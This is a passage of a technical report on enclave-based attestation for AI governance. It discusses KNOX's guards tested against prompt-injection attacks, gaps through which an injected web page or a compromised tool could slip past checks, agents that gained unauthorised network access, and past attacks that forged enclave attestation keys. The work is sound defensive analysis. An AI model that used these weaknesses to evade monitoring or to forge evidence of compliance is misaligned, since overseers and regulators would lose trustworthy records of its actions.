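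A regulator that receives the record checks the quote, recomputes the chain and s, and compares the model weights' hashes with those of the claimed models. It also compares every permitted action with the plan. None of these checks requires contacting the developer's server, and regulators in different countries can run them independently.

It is easier to delete the record of a whole run than the record of one action. If the host crashes or its operator stops the process, KNOX loses everything it has recorded in memory, including unfinished attestations, even though the agent may already have taken actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. A developer could therefore switch off the machine whenever a run went badly and submit records of only the good runs. One remedy would be for the enclave to send each signed manifest to the regulator before the run begins. The regulator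 could then identify abandoned runs by looking for manifests without matching records.

### Exact checks and a fallible judge

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injection attacks involving 333 tools from services such as Gmail and Slack. They turned the tools into functions that return placeholder responses, so no agent sent a real email. They tested each exact guard on up to 400 cases, half of which it was supposed to block, and the regulation guard on up to 150. They used three open models as executors and arranged the cases into workloads of one to six tasks, with up to six agents.

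| Guard | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, all executors | 100% | 100% |
| System call, all executors | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, all executors | 100% | 100% |
| Regulation, with Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Regulation, with Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Regulation, with Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores are expected because the checks are exact. An action either matches the plan or doesn't, and a correctly written program will always give the right answer. A regulator can confirm that the program is correct by reading the code, and the tests add some reassurance that it works.

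However, an exact check can only catch departures from what the plan specifies. In the paper's sample manifest, the planned email has a recipient but no message text, presumably because the planner can't know the text before the executor has done its work. An attacker's web page might then cause the medical agent to email the right doctor the wrong dose, and the record would correctly show that the action matched the plan.

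The regulation guard has no exact answer to compare with. A separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that also serves as planner, reads the legal text and the five facts and judges whether the disclosure is compliant. Duddu and colleagues could only measure how often it was right. The percentages count only cases in which the executor disclosed the data, so each rests on 75 cases at most. With Gemma-3-12B as the executor, the judge missed almost a fifth of the violations. At that rate, 1,000 illegal disclosures would produce about 182 entries that describe an illegal act as compliant and still carry valid signatures, because the signatures certify what the judge answered.

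The quote lets the regulator identify the judge by its hash and test it on other cases. Duddu and colleagues also suggest using several judges, or replacing the judge with formally verified rules. Formal rules would work for "never send lab results to a marketing company", but much of data protection law depends on context. A hospital may do best to treat the judge's label as advice and have a lawyer review the most important disclosures.

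### Overhead and gaps

Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1% for every guard. With all four guards running, the overhead was at most 0.083% for a single agent and 0.419% for several agents in parallel. Producing the quote takes about 4 milliseconds and signing each record takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while the agents take seconds or minutes to do their work.

KNOX's overhead figure isn't comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail, because KNOX's baseline already runs in an enclave, whereas Jin and colleagues compared an enclave with an ordinary server. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks that put the overhead of the enclave itself below 7%. Their figure for KNOX also leaves out the initial hashing of the model weights and the judge model's running time. Adding the regulation guard to an existing agent would require an extra model call at every disclosure.

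A more serious gap is that the quote doesn't directly show that the system-call filters were in place. The monitor covers an agent's request to use a tool, but not what a compromised tool does once it is running. In a separate test with 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the violations. It caught all of those that passed through it but only 48% of those that began inside a tool. Adding the operating system's filters brought the total to 100%. The regulator therefore has the weakest evidence for the part of the system that the monitor doesn't cover.

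The filters also have limits. They control which operations a tool may request, which files it may open, and how many processes it may start. An agent that needs to send email gets permission to open network connections, and the filters as described don't restrict where those connections lead. Duddu and colleagues argue that KNOX could contain agents like those in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which gained unauthorised network access. This seems plausible for a task that needs no network, because the filters can block every connection. For an agent with email, containment would depend on the tool having no exploitable bugs, which trials with placeholder tools can't test.

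KNOX assumes an adversary who can plant malicious text in the sources an agent reads and may control the host's software, but it also assumes that the planner and executor are standard open models from trusted public sources. A company that enters a sandbox to test its own secret model doesn't meet the second assumption. The regulator could check that the same model ran throughout, but a planner trained to write plans that grant unnecessary permissions would also produce a valid record. The regulator would have to read the plans and decide whether each permission was necessary.

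Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might infer which tools an agent used from the timing of its work. They exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, and say that KNOX's guarantees will apply once manufacturers have defended against recent attacks on memory.

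## Does attestation cover the GPUs and hosted services that run large models?

An Intel or AMD quote identifies the program in a confidential virtual machine and the processor that runs it. But most of a large language model's computation happens on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory and firmware. Suppose the medical developer's measured program hashes the approved weights, sends them to the GPU and signs the GPU's answer. The developer controls the host, so it could connect the program to software that imitates a GPU and runs a cheaper model. The program would then sign that model's answer, and the regulator would find nothing wrong with the quote.

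Secrets can also escape between the processor and the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that weights and prompts have to travel between the two, and that the accelerator's debugging features, such as memory dumps, may expose them. The best remedy is an accelerator that isolates, encrypts and attests its own work. A designer can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave and block other programs from using it, an approach Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight", but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted.

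Nvidia has built attestation and encryption into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

### Checking both chips

Composite attestation combines evidence from the processor and the GPU. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for a Hopper GPU:

1. The processor signs a quote for the virtual machine, as usual.
2. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
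3. The GPU returns the nonce with measurements of its own state, signed with an attestation key. It generates this key at start-up and certifies it with a device key embedded in the chip.
4. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements.

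In symbols, the GPU's report is

σ_G = Sign(ak_G, m_G ‖ n)

where ak_G is the GPU's attestation key, m_G its measurements and n the nonce. Unlike m in the processor's quote, m_G doesn't identify the program that the developer wrote, and it doesn't identify the model either. The hash of the weights still has to come from the measured program in the virtual machine.

The virtual machine and the GPU also use a protocol called SPDM to agree on a shared key, and they encrypt everything they send each other. The host carries the data but can't read it or change it unnoticed.

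A verifier also needs to know that the two chips are working together. The developer could run the program next to a fake GPU and forward the nonce to a genuine H100 in another building, which would return a valid report. Checking that both chips signed the same nonce wouldn't reveal this. The virtual machine has to confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the encrypted link. A remote verifier can't see the link, so it relies on the processor's quote to show that approved software made this check. Researchers with a stolen processor key could therefore break GPU attestation too.

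Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat client that, before sending any data, checks for an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an H100 GPU, both in confidential mode. The client also compares the virtual machine's image with a hash that the researchers published. Users don't have to read an attestation quote themselves, but they do have to trust that hash.

### EnclaveX and the cost of encryption

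Schambach and colleagues built EnclaveX to protect the secrets of applications in confidential virtual machines from Kubernetes administrators. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and supervise programs on their servers, and its administrators can open a command line inside an ordinary confidential virtual machine and act as its most powerful user. EnclaveX therefore attests the application as well as the machine, and gives the application its secrets only after both checks pass. It also disables memory dumps in the virtual machine, so the administrator can't use them to copy those secrets.

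The system's root of trust is a configuration and attestation service that runs in its own enclave. The user attests this service and gives it a policy that lists acceptable measurements. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the firmware, which in turn attests to the operating system and a kernel module. The module requests the GPU's attestation report from its driver. Once the service has checked the evidence from both chips, it gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application and signs the hash. If the hash matches the policy, the service releases secrets such as the key to the model weights.

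In the medical example, the regulator could run this service and put the hash of the program containing F in the policy. The regulator would have to trust Intel and Nvidia for the hardware reports and the kernel module for the application's hash. An administrator who exploited a bug in the virtual machine's kernel might be able to make the module sign a false hash without changing the hardware reports. Schambach and colleagues also include physical attacks such as memory probing in their threat model, although hardware vendors exclude attackers with physical access. The paper's experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack.

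They tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, comparing a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one.

| Measure | What they varied | Highest overhead | Lowest overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 to 64 requests at a time | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| Time between tokens | 1 to 64 requests at a time | 73.9% | 35.2% |
| Time to first token | 32 to 1,024 input tokens | 38.3% | 11.2% |

The figures in the first row probably mean that the ordinary machine was up to 62.8% faster, not that the confidential one lost 62.8% of its speed, because a 73.9% longer wait between tokens would reduce throughput by only a little over 40%. If so, a service that needs 100 ordinary GPUs would need between 135 and 163 in confidential mode.

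Most of the overhead comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, because each transfer requires encryption and extra copying. The overhead falls when the GPU has more computing to do per transfer, so a larger model might have less overhead than this one. The overhead is well above the 7% ceiling that Duddu and colleagues cited for KNOX, so a developer should measure it on its own workload. Intel and AMD have technologies that could remove the extra copying, but according to Schambach and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs don't yet support them.

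EnclaveX adds no measurable slowdown to a running confidential virtual machine, because it leaves memory encryption to the hardware. Attestation takes about 1.18 seconds, including about 0.015 seconds for EnclaveX's own check. But the test machine was a pre-production model whose attestation quotes Intel's software couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped the explicit signature check. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise, and they installed the module's signing key by hand. The timing is probably still about right, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate a complete chain of trust.

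### From one GPU to a rack

The largest models need many GPUs, and confidential data passes over the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude these connections from their guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support work spread across several GPUs. It concludes that enclaves suit limited tasks on one GPU better than frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands.

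Nvidia's newest hardware has made the earlier report's statement about several GPUs out of date. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that production has begun. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale, but the H200 results are a good reason to wait for an independent test.

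A rack is enough to serve many large models but only a small part of a training cluster. A run on 1,000 GPUs would need 14 such racks. The verifier would need evidence from each rack and would have to know that the software keeps unattested machines out of the run. Nvidia sells software that encrypts network traffic for these racks, but encryption alone doesn't show that the machine at the other end is running approved code.

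### What customers can obtain

A customer who rents a machine and supplies the model can already get attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that H100 support was generally available in Google's Confidential Space, the technology behind DeepMind's double-blind pilot, and that confidential virtual machines with a Blackwell GPU were in preview. Google also released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device so that only an attested server can read it. Confidential Space customers can now have Intel's attestation service check the evidence, so they needn't rely on Google to verify its own cloud. Tech Edition lists 11 other providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud.

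Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for companies with their own servers. It combines a processor enclave, a confidential GPU and a key broker that releases the model only after attestation. Nvidia's list of what the design doesn't protect against includes bugs in the application and an operator who shuts the system down. The design also doesn't secure network connections between applications, so if filter F and the model ran as separate applications, the medical developer would have to secure the connection between them.

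The developer has fewer options if its service relies on a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini. *Beyond Training* examined vendor documents from 22 May 2026 and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock offered enclave-backed answers through its API. Google and AWS sell enclaves, but a customer who sends a question to a model on Vertex AI or Bedrock doesn't get an attestation quote for the machine that answers it. Google's June 2026 announcements concern machines that customers rent, so they don't change this finding. The survey left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely duplicates OpenAI's own.

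*Beyond Training* rates enclave-backed inference as "near-term", meaning companies could offer it within about two to three years. It attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions, not missing technology. DeepMind's pilot supports this, since Google ran one of its own Gemini models in a GPU enclave. *Beyond Training* gives a hardware-backed certificate for each answer a lower rating, "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years). This may be too pessimistic for a basic version, because Jin and colleagues' guardrail system already attaches a quote to each answer, although its language model ran outside the enclave.

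Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates "governance-grade" use of enclaves on accelerators as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. PAL\*M, KNOX and DeepMind's pilot all used an H100, so prototypes now exist for evaluations and for records of an agent's actions. The rating is easier to defend as a judgement about security. Ansari cites attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use, and notes that owners can't update the cryptography built into chips if somebody breaks it. ANSSI adds that confidential computing lacks security certifications, though it still considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence.

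The two ratings mostly measure different things. *Beyond Training* assesses whether companies could sell the feature and, separately, how well it protects against 12 combinations of attacker role and capability. Of the nine that apply to enclave-backed inference, the protection is adequate against two, partial against six and inadequate against one. A regulator who wants honest developers to document their work could start with existing products, but one who expects developers to attack their own servers would need something stronger.

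### Private services that outsiders can inspect

Private inference services, such as the one designed in *OpenPcc* (2026), use enclaves to stop providers from reading users' prompts. These services also show how a large service could let outsiders check its software.

In June 2026, Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines with Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's security chip. For any component that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware and promises to publish all the software for inspection. Researchers can also test live machines. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so users don't have to check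 anything.

Outsiders can inspect this software, but Apple alone decides which versions its devices accept. A regulator would want a say in that decision. Apple also planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so its announcement partly describes plans. To certify that a filter had checked an answer, the service would need to issue a signed record of the check.

Inspecting a service can reveal flaws that attestation misses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the attestation measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system which hardware is present. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could have used false tables to give fake devices access to protected memory, exposing users' messages or encryption keys. The attestation would still have passed, so a verifier who only compared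 the measurement with the published one would not have found the problem. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the start-up software to check the tables' signatures.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, not a product. Because not all accelerators support confidential computing, the design puts a small "loader" program in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts prompts and weights, passes them to the accelerator and encrypts the results. It runs only programs signed by a server, which first checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server releases the decryption keys once a TPM has attested to the loader's integrity. Until hardware support improves, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor.

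Two of Anthropic's ideas for later versions would be useful for governance. The loader could require a safety classifier's signature before running the model, and outside parties could check the code and run their own key servers. In the medical example, the loader could refuse any question that a safety filter hadn't signed, and the regulator could withhold the keys from unapproved software. Anthropic says it is too early to predict which features it might offer. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives one writer's forecast of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

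### Are enclaves only practical for small models?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that governance through enclaves is viable now for "smaller and distilled models" (distilled models are small ones trained to imitate larger ones), while frontier systems must wait until the protection extends to GPUs. The evidence is a test of DeepSeek models on Intel TDX without a GPU, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 25.67 tokens per second. In the same test, GPUs were about 12 times faster than CPUs on average. The small model ran more slowly outside the enclave, at 10.25 tokens per second. Encryption can't speed up a model, so the two setups probably differed in some other way.

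The claim about small models is sound, but the limit Gomes describes is out of date because the H100 and H200 systems discussed above extend the protection to a GPU.

The practical limit now depends on how many GPUs a model needs. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits on one GPU with room for its working data. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least eight GPUs, so the protection must also cover the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A hospital could therefore demand composite attestation for a mid-sized medical model today, but attestation for the largest models would depend on newer hardware such as Vera Rubin.

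Small models are also the easiest to run without an enclave. A hospital can require certificates when it buys a service, but that wouldn't stop someone from running the same open model at home to get around its safeguards.

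## Whom and what must a verifier trust?

A hospital that accepts certificates from filter F's enclave depends on several companies and people, whom the certificate may not mention, instead of on the developer's word that F ran. Each of the five premises about the enclave key relies on at least one of these companies or people.

### The parties behind the five premises

The first premise, that nobody can forge a signature, relies on cryptographers' work. It came under scrutiny in late 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on cryptography. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to withstand such computers, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a review group of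 cryptographers found no practical break.

Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, write in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that a second announcement that week has much larger immediate implications. They advise people to keep their software up to date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in current encryption systems. Updating software may not be enough for an enclave, because owners can't replace cryptography built into a chip. A regulator should therefore ask chip makers how they would replace their root keys.

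The chip maker is responsible for the second premise, that the attestation key exists only in genuine hardware. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a common technique in which the manufacturer burns a secret key into the hardware while building the machine. The verifier must assume that nobody kept a copy and that the manufacturer never certifies a key held anywhere else, since it cannot check either assumption from a quote.

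Isolation, the third premise, depends on the processor's designers and firmware developers, who often work for the same company. After they fix a bug, verifiers must also refuse machines without the fix, and many leave that decision to an attestation service. In a 2022 case called SGX.Fail, listed in a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept their "trusted" status for months after the flaws became public. A hospital that checked only for that status would have accepted a vulnerable machine.

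The fourth premise depends on the people who wrote and reviewed the measured code. After auditing WhatsApp's AI service, Trail of Bits concluded that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. A developer that skips such a review still gets equally valid attestation quotes.

When something goes wrong, outsiders may not be able to tell which party failed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a company that forwards prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. This doesn't show that an enclave failed, since the secrets could have leaked before they reached one.

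The fifth premise depends on whoever publishes the reference values. If the developer publishes the value for F, the regulator is again relying on the developer's word, unless it can trace the value to source code.

| Role | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro enclave | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies the attestation key | Intel | AMD | AWS | Nvidia |
| Writes the firmware or hypervisor that isolates the workload | Intel | AMD | AWS | Nvidia |
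| Cloud provider's part | Controls physical access | Controls physical access | Is the root of trust | Controls physical access |
| Interprets the evidence | Intel's service, another company's, or the verifier's own software | Another company's service or the verifier's own software | Another company's service or the verifier's own software | The verifier's own software, with Nvidia's service for revoked certificates |
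| Writes the measured code | The developer and its suppliers | The developer and its suppliers | The developer and its suppliers | Nvidia |
| Publishes reference values | Whoever builds the virtual machine's image | Whoever builds the virtual machine's image | Whoever builds the enclave's image | Nvidia |

If the developer owns its servers, it takes the cloud provider's place in the third row. If a service uses TDX with an Nvidia GPU, the verifier must trust everyone in both columns.

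Any one of these parties could cause a false certificate to pass. For illustration, if six parties each had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. One company often fills several roles, which gives the regulator fewer companies to vet but means that a single failure can undermine several premises at once.

### What the vendors exclude

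Ethereum IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum blockchain project, points out that SGX and SEV-SNP don't protect against a processor maker that holds master keys, just as Nitro doesn't protect against AWS.

The group also compares enclaves with hardware security modules, which are dedicated devices that hold keys and physically resist tampering. On a seven-level scale of security assurance, it puts security modules at levels 5 to 7 and enclaves at levels 2 to 4. But a security module couldn't replace F's enclave, because if F ran on an ordinary server, the module would keep the signing key safe but sign whatever that server sent.

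In 2025, two research teams attacked secrets in SGX, including attestation keys, using memory interposers, which are devices placed between the processor and memory. Intel replied that its memory encryption is not meant to stop such attacks, as it had explained in 2021. The encryption provides limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, but it doesn't stop that person from altering data in memory or putting old data back. Intel said it had no plans to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In October, researchers extended one of the attacks to newer processors, and Intel maintained its position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

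This leaves verifiers without their usual remedy of refusing outdated firmware, because a vendor that considers an attack out of scope may never release a new version to require. Intel recommends an encryption mode that checks memory integrity, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks that redirect memory access. The October attack covered both processor families, but it only read memory.

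A company that rents a server can reasonably accept Intel's exclusion of physical attacks, because it mostly worries about other customers and about dishonest administrators who attack through software. The cloud provider guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if customers learned that its staff opened servers to steal data.

A regulator's position differs from a cloud customer's because the company it wants to check may own the server. The medical developer could attack the enclave unobserved for as long as it liked. The harm would also spread further than when a cloud customer loses its own secrets, because a developer that extracts a signing key can forge any number of certificates about other people's safety.

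Intel advises anyone who relies on a quote to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. The regulator could therefore accept quotes only from machines that an approved cloud provider claims as its own. The rule seems sensible, but it makes the cloud provider a trusted party again, and removing the need to trust the provider was one of the main reasons for using TDX.

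### From a measurement back to source code

An enclave's measurement is a hash of the compiled program, but reviewers read the source code because compiled programs are very hard to read. Somebody therefore has to show that the program was built from the reviewed source. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added code to the company's software on the server that built it. The source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

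The established solution is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into the same program, bit for bit. The regulator can build its own copy of F, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the quote. For this step, the regulator doesn't need to trust the developer's build server or any chip maker.

Reproducible builds take a lot of work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists timestamps, file order and folder locations among the things that can change a build's output. Everything the program depends on must be reproducible too. Debian, a large free operating system, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that weren't reproducible fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. The method helps only if independent people keep repeating the builds, which they can't do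 when the source is secret.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose building the program inside an enclave instead:

1. The enclave starts from a public image, which includes the compiler.
2. It downloads the source code and build instructions into a sandbox.
3. A small program outside the sandbox records the hash of what arrived.
4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the hash of the finished program.
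5. The platform signs a quote that covers both hashes and the enclave's measurement, and the quote goes into a public log.

In symbols, the quote is

σ = Sign(ak, m_b ‖ H(S) ‖ H(P))

where m_b is the measurement of the build enclave, S the source and build instructions, and P the finished program. The order of steps 3 and 4 is important because build instructions are themselves programs, and malicious ones might try to change the record of the source. The recording program accepts the first hash only once, before any of those instructions run.

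The prototype runs on AWS Nitro. It built five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, as well as the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, without changes to their source code. Building nine small programs and two large ones took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, an increase of 14%. A more secure sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. Starting each enclave took another 42 seconds on average. These delays are small for software that changes every few weeks.

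Attestable builds would suit the medical developer if it wanted to keep F's source secret. An auditor could read the source under a confidentiality agreement and publish H(S). The build quote links H(S) to the finished program, and anyone with that program can compute the measurement that F's enclave should have. A hospital could then check that F came from the audited source without seeing that source.

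However, the regulator would then rely on one enclave to attest to the code in another. If both use the same vendor's chips, someone with a stolen attestation key could forge both the build quote and the quote for F. A reproducible build doesn't have this weakness. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend that at least the first build image be reproducible. They also suggest repeating a reproducible build in enclaves from several vendors and comparing the results. If the results match, a user needs only one of the vendors to be honest and doesn't have to decide which.

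Certificates for a live service are harder to protect than certificates for builds. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that their design needs enclaves to prevent tampering but not to keep the workload's data secret, so many known attacks that only read data don't affect it. F's enclave, however, must keep its key secret if it signs certificates with that key. A company can also rebuild its software on a newer platform if researchers break the old one, but the medical service can't go back and answer last year's questions in a better enclave.

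The prototype uses Nitro, whose trust model Hugenroth and colleagues consider slightly weaker than those of Intel and AMD because the trusted components sit outside the main processor. They know of no successful attack on Nitro enclaves, but they think this may be because researchers have less access to the hardware. A medical developer that rented its server from AWS would probably have the same limited access.

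### Do enclaves reduce trust or move it?

Supporters argue that enclaves separate two jobs that one company used to do. Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that they "decouple who runs the chip" from who secures it. WhatsApp's AI service, for example, uses AMD and Nvidia chips, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that its enclaves are meant to hide data even from Meta's administrators. A former WhatsApp engineer, in Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, describes this as a change from "we promise not to look" to "we cannot look".

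Supporters also don't think that successful attacks refute the idea. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that the attacks show there is now a boundary worth attacking and improving. It mentions that Signal, the private messaging app, has used SGX attestation since 2017. According to *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, enclaves also build 40% of the blocks on Ethereum. Widespread use shows that many organisations find enclaves worth having, but it is weaker evidence that enclaves would stop a determined owner, which is what the medical regulator cares about.

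Critics reply that users still have to trust someone. EFF, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), questions whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem, though it is less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a person's own device. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, written by researchers for Tech Policy Press, finds enclaves insufficient for the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. The ACLU's *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by dkg, says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta. Even *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a broadly favourable essay, says that users today cannot fully verify any such service and still have to place significant trust in the hardware maker, among others.

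I think the critics are right that enclaves move trust, but their conclusion fits private messaging better than governance.

A messaging app can avoid the need for an enclave by leaving AI out or running a small model on the phone, which is safer for its users. The hospital's alternative to an enclave is usually the developer's unsupported promise. Intel has much less to gain than the developer from a false certificate about a medical filter, so the hospital is better off trusting Intel, provided the developer can't break the chip's security.

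The drawback is that many certificates then depend on the same few companies. Without an enclave, a lie by the medical developer affects one service, but a flaw in TDX could discredit certificates from every service that uses it. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from both an Intel and an AMD enclave, though running F twice costs more and doesn't help if F itself has a bug.

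### Legal compulsion and control by the owner

A government might also order a vendor to cooperate. The ACLU lists legal compulsion, from any jurisdiction where a company operates, among its reasons not to rely on Meta's promises. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT users' logs, including deleted chats. Both examples concern companies that run AI services, not chip makers. This report assumes, without evidence from these sources, that a government could force a chip maker to certify a key held outside genuine hardware.

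The possibility that a government could secretly compel a vendor probably matters little to a national medical regulator, whose own government would have easier ways to influence it. It matters much more for a treaty. Intel, AMD, AWS and Nvidia are all American companies, so a rival state would have to assume that the United States would not secretly compel them. Requiring signatures from both Intel and AMD wouldn't help, because the same government could give orders to both.

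An older objection is that attestation lets others control what people run on their own computers. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" in 2002. A year later, Seth Schoen of the EFF proposed an "owner override", which would let a computer's owner produce an attestation that didn't match the software running on it. A bank or website could then not use attestation to dictate which programs its customers ran.

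In 2013, the German security agency BSI raised a similar concern about personal computers, rather than enclaves on servers. It said that using Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant losing some control over the operating system and hardware, but could improve security for people who would rather trust the manufacturer than manage security themselves.

An owner override would make governance certificates worthless, because the medical developer could use it to claim that F was running when it wasn't. The regulator wants the property that Stallman and Schoen opposed, which is that owners can't make their machines misreport what they are running. Their objection is strongest for personal computers and weaker for a company that sells medical advice to the public. A law could require attestation only from companies that sell such services, leaving people free to run whatever they like on their own machines.

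## How have enclave attestations been forged?

Two of the five premises behind an enclave key concern the hardware. The attestation key must exist only in genuine chips, and the chip must stop outsiders from reading or altering an enclave. Researchers have broken both premises many times since 2018. The early attacks used only software, and Intel fixed them with updates. Some newer attacks use a cheap device attached to the server's memory, and no update can fix them.

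### Early attacks on SGX

Foreshadow (August 2018) showed that software on the same computer could read an SGX enclave's data from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The paper used this method to extract the attestation key from the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs quotes. With that key, an attacker could sign quotes for enclaves that had never existed.

Plundervolt (December 2019) showed that an administrator could use software to lower the processor's voltage until an enclave made arithmetic mistakes, and that the faulty results revealed encryption keys. SGAxe (June 2020) again extracted attestation keys, this time from a machine that Intel still rated as fully trusted. A verifier who carried out every check correctly would have accepted quotes forged with those keys.

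Intel responded to all three by updating its microcode (low-level instructions that control how a processor runs programs) or other firmware. Verifiers could then refuse machines without the updates.

### What newer memory encryption leaves out

Enclaves on servers often hold whole virtual machines, so they need much more protected memory than the first SGX enclaves did. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel weakened SGX's memory encryption when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers, to raise the protected memory limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. AMD's design has similar weaknesses, and Wilke's doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP traces several attacks to them.

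In simplified form, the processor computes

e = E(k, a, d)

where d is the data, a is its address in memory, k is the encryption key and e is the encrypted value that goes to the memory chips. This design has two weaknesses.

The first is that if a program writes the same d to the same address twice, e is the same both times. Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and someone watching the memory sees the encrypted values 7F, C2, C2, 7F. The observer can tell that the first and last entries match, but not which value means "yes". If the observer then learns one entry from another source, they know all four. Cryptographic keys are vulnerable to this because signing software handles a key in small pieces, each with few possible values.

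The second is the lack of a freshness check, so the processor can't detect whether an encrypted value is the latest one written to its address. Suppose filter F stores a maximum dose of 100 mg and later replaces it with 50 mg. An attacker can restore the old encrypted value without knowing the key or reading any data. The processor then decrypts it correctly, and F allows a dose of 80 mg. This resembles the rollback attack on a sealed file, but it happens in memory while the program is running.

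A counter t that increases with every write would help with both problems:

e = E(k, a, t, d)

The same data would then encrypt differently each time, and an old encrypted value would no longer decrypt correctly. But the processor would have to protect every counter from tampering. For example, an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of memory would take up 128 gigabytes on a one-terabyte server, and checking the counters would slow down memory access.

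### Reading keys from memory

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that only observe memory traffic. Both attacks exploit the first weakness and also require control of the host's software.

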